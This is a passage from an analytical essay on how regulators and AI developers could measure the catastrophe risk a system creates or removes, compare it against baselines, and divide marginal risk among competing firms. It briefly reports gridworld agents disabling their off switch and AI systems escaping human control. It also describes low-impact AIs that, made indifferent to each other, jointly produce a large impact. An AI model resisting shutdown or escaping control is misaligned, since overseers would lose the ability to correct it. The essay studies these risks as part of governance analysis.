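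The two definitions give different figures for the treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) calculates that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. Their definition counts everyone Treatment 2 kills as harmed, including those the disease would have killed, because the treatment caused their deaths. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, but Treatment 2 would have saved only four fifths of them, so 16% count as harmed.

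Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so withholding treatment would look better than Treatment 2. That is true if the hospital considers only harm. Under the full rule of Richens and colleagues, withholding treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the hospital would withhold treatment only if λ were above 3. The objection does apply to a regulator that considers only created risk, because a system that does nothing would then always score best.

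Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition sometimes finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries a rescue and another will shoot him if he doesn't, so the soldier dies whatever the officer does. But if the test holds fixed that the first sniper never fired, the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the causal definition is also hard to compute when there are many variables, but they expect most practical cases to involve only a few.

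Under the causal definition, an AI system would be responsible for the war that pre-empts another war. But the 16% for Treatment 1 suggests that a very capable system would also be responsible for catastrophes it could have prevented and didn't, which would give it a reason to intervene everywhere. The default action seems the safer choice for an account of created risk, with a separate check for catastrophes the system would cause in worlds where one was going to happen anyway.

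### The case for a single net figure

The argument for counting only the net figure has three premises:

1. What matters about a catastrophe is whether it happens, not who or what causes it.
2. Whoever decides about a system is choosing between a world with it and a world without it.
3. Added catastrophe probability is the difference in risk between those two worlds.

A regulator who wants as few catastrophes as possible should therefore go by the net change in risk. Giving extra weight to created risk will sometimes lead the regulator to choose the system that leaves the higher total risk. Suppose one system removes 0.6 percentage points of a 1.0% background risk and creates 0.15, while another removes 0.3 and creates none. The first leaves a total risk of 0.55% and the second leaves 0.70%, but a regulator who counts created risk three times as heavily as removed risk would choose the second.

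Statisticians have made this argument about medicine. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it dangerously misguided to base treatment on outcomes that nobody can observe. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, a counterfactual policy will in general let more people die. Supporters of the counterfactual approach gave an example where only their analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment, but *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) shows that an ordinary analysis also detects it if it uses the same data.

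Suppose a player of Russian roulette has to choose between a revolver with six chambers and one with seven, each holding a single bullet. The seven-chamber revolver is safer. But if the two outcomes are independent, in 14.3% of cases switching to it saves a player who would have died, and in 11.9% it kills one who would have lived. Counting a life saved by the switch as half a life lost to it would make the player keep the more dangerous gun. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends unequal weights in general but agrees that they make little sense here. It argues that the right weights depend on the decision, just as ordinary preferences do.

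The first premise is more convincing for catastrophes than for medicine. A patient may reasonably care whether the danger comes from the doctor or the disease, and a treatment may save one patient in a way that kills another. If a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, the people who benefit when a system removes one risk are mostly the same people who bear the risk it creates.

The second premise is the weak one, because there are usually more than two options. If the developer in the first example can release the part of its system that cuts the background risk to 0.4% without the part that creates 0.7 points, the regulator can keep the total risk at 0.4%. It gives up that option if it approves the whole package because 1.1% is close to 1.0%. The regulator could still use net figures if it compared the whole package with the protective part alone, because the risky part would then add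 0.7 points with nothing to offset them.

### The case for separate accounts

The argument for separate accounts is mainly about what a regulator can know and enforce:

1. A developer gains by overstating the risk its system removes.
2. Nobody can observe the catastrophes that a system prevented.
3. Under a net cap, every point of removed risk that a developer claims lets it create another.

If all three hold, a net cap lets a developer offset real danger with the least reliable number in the assessment. Suppose the developer claims that its system removes 0.6 points of risk, but it actually removes 0.3. The system still creates 0.7, so the total risk is 1.4% and the system has added four times what the regulator allows. If the regulator had capped created risk separately, the false claim would not have helped the developer meet that cap.

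Keeping separate accounts of created and removed risk doesn't stop a developer from understating the risk its system creates. The argument against giving credit for removed risk is only that it adds a second way to cheat, by overstating the risk removed. This argument is weakest where removed risk is easy to verify, for example when a system finds a flaw in a power grid's controls and engineers confirm the repair.

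Harm that a system causes can be capped separately from harm it prevents, at least in narrow domains. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies programs that help experts classify cases. It counts harm when an expert who would have been right alone would be wrong with the program, and looks for settings that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. Cases where the program corrects an expert's mistake do not raise the limit. Even in this domain, estimating or bounding the average harm from observational data requires assumptions.

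### Giving partial credit

Giving a system no credit for the risks it removes can raise the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA lowers that risk by 0.6 percentage points but unavoidably adds 0.15, because a thief could use its list of dangerous sequences. The total risk then falls from 1.0% to 0.55%. A cap of 0.1 points on created risk alone would ban the system and keep the total at 1.0%.

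A regulator could give partial credit instead. If c is the share of removed risk that counts, the rule is

created risk − c · removed risk ≤ cap

With a cap of 0.1 points, the two systems fare as follows:

| System | Created | Removed | Full credit (c = 1) | Half credit (c = 0.5) | No credit (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates as much as the net cap allows | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10, passes | 0.40, fails | 0.70, fails |
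| Screens DNA orders | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.45, passes | −0.15, passes | 0.15, fails |

Half credit counts created risk twice as heavily as removed risk, which is equivalent to a harm aversion of λ = 1. It separates these two systems, but a large enough reduction can still offset a large new danger. A system that removed 0.9 points of risk could create 0.55 and pass. A separate ceiling on created risk, at 0.2 points for example, would block that system and still allow the DNA screening.

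Giving a system no credit for the risks it removes resembles the gridworld penalties that counted only losses, under which agents disabled their off switch. But a measure of the risk a system creates would count any catastrophe that disabling the switch made more likely, so the resemblance is only partial.

Credit should also end when the danger would have gone away without the system. If a government was going to introduce its own DNA screening in two years, the system removes 0.6 points until then and little or nothing afterwards. The stolen list would remain dangerous, so an unchanged system could pass in its first year and fail in its third.

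## Baselines for successive models and competing developers

A system that screens DNA orders stops earning credit once a government would have removed the same danger without it. AI developers apply similar reasoning to the dangers their own models create. If a rival's model already gives attackers the help they need, another model with the same abilities may make little difference. Developers call the risk that one model adds marginal risk, and the total risk absolute risk. A baseline for marginal risk has to account for a long series of models from several companies.

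### What developers compare with

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four baselines a developer might use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' published safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

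According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it is often unclear whether a "post-AI" baseline, meaning one with current AI systems, should include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of catastrophe was 0.20% in 2021 and would be 0.30% today without modern AI. Competitors' models add 0.50 percentage points, the company's earlier models add 0.40, and its new model adds 0.05, bringing today's total to 1.25%.

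| Baseline | Risk under the baseline | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was in 2021 | 0.20% | 1.05 points |
| Today's world without modern AI | 0.30% | 0.95 points |
| Today's world without this company's models | 0.80% | 0.45 points |
| Today's world with every model already available | 1.20% | 0.05 points |

The first row is an initial-state baseline, and it attributes to the company 0.10 points that have nothing to do with AI. The second is an inaction baseline for the whole industry, which has no counterpart in the gridworld experiments because they had only one agent to switch off. The third is an inaction baseline for the company. The last row resembles the stepwise baseline because it leaves every earlier release in place and measures only the effect of the latest one.

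A baseline with a fixed year in it can therefore belong to the first row or the second. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This baseline fixes the tools and lets the rest of the world change, so it is closer to the second row. A rise in the number of would-be terrorists since 2021 would not count as risk added by the model.

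### Fixed standards and moving standards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice from the industry's side. The forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A static standard keeps the risk threshold of some date, such as 2023, even as the world changes. It is consistent and easy to understand, but a company that keeps to it may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The second objection also applies to the initial-state baseline. A company that had to hold the world's total risk at its 2023 level would have the same reason to interfere with other people as the agent at the sushi belt.

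The alternative is to count only what a model adds to what is already possible. This standard adjusts as the world changes, but the forum warns that it can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one even though none crosses a threshold.

Suppose a regulator lets each release add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, measured against the models already available. A company makes ten releases that add 0.09 points each. Every release passes, but together they raise the risk from 0.30% to 1.20%, an increase of 0.9 points, nine times the limit for a single release. If the regulator had used the world before the first release as a fixed baseline, the second release would have failed because it would have brought the total increase to 0.18 points.

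This happens because the limit applies to each step without counting earlier ones. The stepwise comparison itself does not cause the problem, since signed steps add up to the difference from the inaction baseline. A regulator could keep a running total, like the shield that kept a budget of added risk. With a budget of 0.5 points, the first five releases would use 0.45 and the sixth would exceed it.

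A limit per release also favours companies that release often. A company could add 0.9 points through ten small releases that each pass, even though a single model adding that much would fail. A limit per year would prevent this for a single company, but four companies adding 0.09 points each would still add 0.36 points a year in total.

The limit should also be set in percentage points, not as a percentage of the existing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* illustrates the reason by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A relative limit also becomes looser as the risk grows over a series of releases. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by a tenth of its current level, ten releases can take it from 0.30% to 0.78%, with the first adding up to 0.03 percentage points and the tenth up to 0.07.

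Alaga and Chen expect that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model will appear incrementally safe while the industry's cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that the increase may go undetected, because developers who report only marginal risk have no figure that would show it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

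A moving baseline can avoid some of this if it moves only after a proper check. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company decides whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one. Suppose each update adds 1 point to a model's score on some test of ability, and a rise of 3 points triggers an assessment. If the company compared each update with the one before, it would never assess the model again. Comparing with the last assessed version triggers an assessment at every third update, because the small increases add up. (Google DeepMind also requires that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.) Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than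 all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed. Rules like these determine when a company reassesses risk, but it still needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

A moving baseline can also become stricter over time. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If trains become safer, that baseline becomes stricter. A baseline taken from competitors' models, however, can become looser after a single careless release.

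### When any one of four firms is enough

A post-AI baseline stops resembling the stepwise baseline when there are several companies. In the gridworlds, an agent's earlier actions became part of the baseline only after the agent had received a penalty for them. A company's post-AI baseline also includes other companies' actions, and their baselines can include its actions. Every company's baseline can then include the same danger, so that no company counts it as marginal risk.

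Suppose four firms can each deploy a model that would help terrorists make a weapon. The terrorists need only one model, so the chance of catastrophe rises by 2 percentage points whether one firm deploys or all four do. If each firm measures how much its own deployment adds, assuming the other three deploy, each gets 0. All four firms therefore stay within a limit of 0.1 percentage points, even though their deployments together add 2.

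The risk would not disappear from the firms' figures if they deployed one after another and each compared the risk with that of the day before. The first firm's figure would be 2 points and the others' would be 0, so the whole risk would be counted once. It disappears only when each firm includes the others' future deployments in its baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against such baselines, since each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. In the example, either expectation about competitors confirms itself. If each firm expects the others to deploy, each finds a marginal risk of 0 and deploys, whereas if each expects them to hold back, each finds 2 points and holds back.

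Meta's 2025 safety framework has a test with the same weakness. Williams and colleagues report that Meta counts a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. None of the four models would meet this condition. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

One way to make the four figures add up is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it. Imagine the firms deploying in some order, and record how much each one adds when its turn comes. A firm's share is its average over all possible orders. Four firms can deploy in 24 orders, and each firm comes first in 6 of them, so its share is

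(6 · 2 + 18 · 0) / 24 = 0.5 percentage points

The four shares add up to 2, and every firm fails a limit of 0.1.

The shares can differ between firms. Suppose one of the four firms has weaker safeguards, so that the added risk is 3 points if it deploys and 2 points if only careful firms do. The careless firm adds 3 points when it comes first and 1 point otherwise, which averages 1.5 points over the possible orders. The three careful firms still get 0.5 points each, so the shares again sum to 3 points. If each firm is instead measured against a baseline in which the others deploy, the careful firms add nothing and the careless firm adds 1 point, so 2 of the 3 points are assigned to no firm.

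A Shapley share is a poor guide to how much one firm can change the risk. If a firm with a share of 0.5 points withdraws its model, the risk does not fall at all, because the other three firms' models are still available. The shares also shrink as firms enter the market. With twenty firms, each has a share of 0.1 points and meets the limit, but the total added risk is still 2 points. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk has to set a cap for the group first and then decide how to divide it.

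Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for cases like this to arise in misuse: attackers would have to know about the rival's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a terrorist may use a well-known model without knowing that a less famous one would help more.

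This reasoning applies even less to accidents, because accidental harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice to 1 in 100,000 of its users and has a million users, so it endangers 10 people. If a company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it endangers another 1,000, and the rival's weak safeguards do not reduce that number.

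The risks of losing control of different AI systems also largely add up. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, a second could double it. If each of four firms independently created a 2% risk, the total would be 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. The fourth firm would still add 1.9 percentage points, so including its competitors in the baseline would barely reduce its measured risk. The risks of different models may be correlated, since companies use similar methods, and the fourth firm would then add less.

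### Many systems with a low impact each

Armstrong and Levinstein raise a version of this problem at the end of their 2015 paper on low-impact AI. They warn that a series of AIs might have a large impact through their individual decisions even if no single AI does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They describe this as a patch for one issue and would have preferred a proof that no others remain.

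The patch works for the four firms. Each would calculate its marginal risk as if the other three did not exist, get 2 points, and exceed the limit.

But an earlier example in the same paper deliberately uses the same kind of indifference to produce a large impact. People want to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth is a large impact. So the people ask two AIs, Alice and Bob, for one coordinate each. Alice cares only about worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so giving the correct first coordinate has little impact, and Alice gives it. Bob gives the second for the same reason, since he cares only about worlds where Alice is off. Because both are in fact on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

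Two models could together help somebody build a weapon even if neither would be sufficient alone. One might be good at design and the other at solving problems in the laboratory. A firm that tested its model as if no other existed would miss this risk.

The two cases are mirror images, as the figures for two firms show (in percentage points):

| How the models combine | One firm alone | One firm, given the other | Both firms | Shapley share of each |
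|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model is enough | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The attacker needs both | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An auditor could calculate both figures for each firm and take the larger one. That works for both rows of the table but not in general. Williams and colleagues describe someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. One mine alone would not have caused the disease, and adding any one mine to the other four makes no difference. Both figures are therefore 0 for every mine, even though the worker falls ill. A Shapley split would assign a fifth of the harm to each mine.

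Each mining company could correctly say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker. But when several parties contribute to one harm, courts in some jurisdictions drop the test of what would have happened otherwise, so they would still hold every company liable. Pre-emption caused trouble for the same test in the military drone example. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face such liability too, especially a company that recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor. They did not attempt a full legal analysis.

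Somebody has to test models together to find such combinations in advance. Four models form 15 combinations, counting each model alone, and twenty form over a million. Testers could start with pairs of models whose strengths differ, but no company has access to all of its rivals' unreleased models.

### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Most of these references were new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an extreme emergency. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first versions did not mention the idea.

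OpenAI has the most explicit clause on competing developers. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

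The last of these requirements is weaker than it looks. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 51% and they would still be more protective than the rival's. How far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore depends almost entirely on how it judges the effect on overall risk.

The clause applies to safeguards, while the threshold for biological weapons keeps its fixed 2021 baseline. OpenAI uses a pre-AI baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and, if a rival has been careless, a post-AI baseline to decide how well to protect it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has the same 2021 baseline. When OpenAI (2026) announced that framework, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach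 to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept its security against theft as adequate if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. For models that could automate AI research, Google DeepMind does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for deployment, but it may still accept security that matches theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the previous version of the company's framework a lower score for defining risk tolerance because that version let marginal risk relative to competitors justify deployment.

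Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its existing level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

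The July version contains more safeguards against misleading use of marginal risk than the other two policies. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses marginal risk as part of its justification for going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

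These rules make a marginal argument visible, which is much of what Alaga and Chen asked for, but they do not limit how large the total risk may become. Anthropic also defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, and in the example of the four firms, each firm could describe the risks from the other three as unavoidable.

### What one decision can change

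The best argument for a marginal baseline is that a company controls only its own decisions. If three firms will deploy whatever happens, the fourth cannot lower the 2 points by holding back, and an estimate that showed such a reduction would be false. Anthropic also argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, because the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

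Marginal risk is also usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence, and a comparison can be informative even if both probabilities are uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends it for risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. A chatbot shouldn't be held responsible for all the hacking in the world. For a new risk, such as an AI system escaping human control, a pre-AI baseline is close to 0, so the choice between marginal and absolute risk makes little difference unless a company includes other AI systems in the baseline.

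These arguments justify measuring marginal risk, but they do less to justify weakening safeguards because a competitor has weakened its own. To do that safely, a company has to know what the rival's model can do, how well the rival protects it, and that the total risk will stay the same. Williams and colleagues point out that even the first of these is hard to know. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that can't settle this for its own model is unlikely to do better with a rival's. Rivals also have good reasons to keep some safeguards secret. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards will weaken its own protections when it shouldn't, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

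Even when the estimates are correct, a baseline that covers only one decision at a time doesn't show that the danger has become harder to reverse. In the earlier example, three careful firms and one careless firm together add 3 points. If the careful firms lower their safeguards to match the careless firm's, the total stays at 3, and each can truthfully say that it added nothing. Before, the careless firm could have brought the total back to 2 points by improving its own safeguards, but now all four firms have to improve. The careless firm's Shapley share has also fallen from 1.5 to 0.75, so it looks better because the other firms lowered their safeguards.

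Other industries rarely accept the argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more fatal crashes. They mention biology as a partial exception, since one more laboratory working with a virus that many already study may add little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so someone can assess their combined risk.

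Without such a regulator, companies can make their promises depend on one another's behaviour. Anthropic's policy includes two such commitments for its most capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. In the four-firm example, these are the cases where no other firm has deployed a dangerous model, so holding back would prevent the whole 2 points. The commitments do not apply if even one competitor is careless. They also depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic acknowledges it will often lack.
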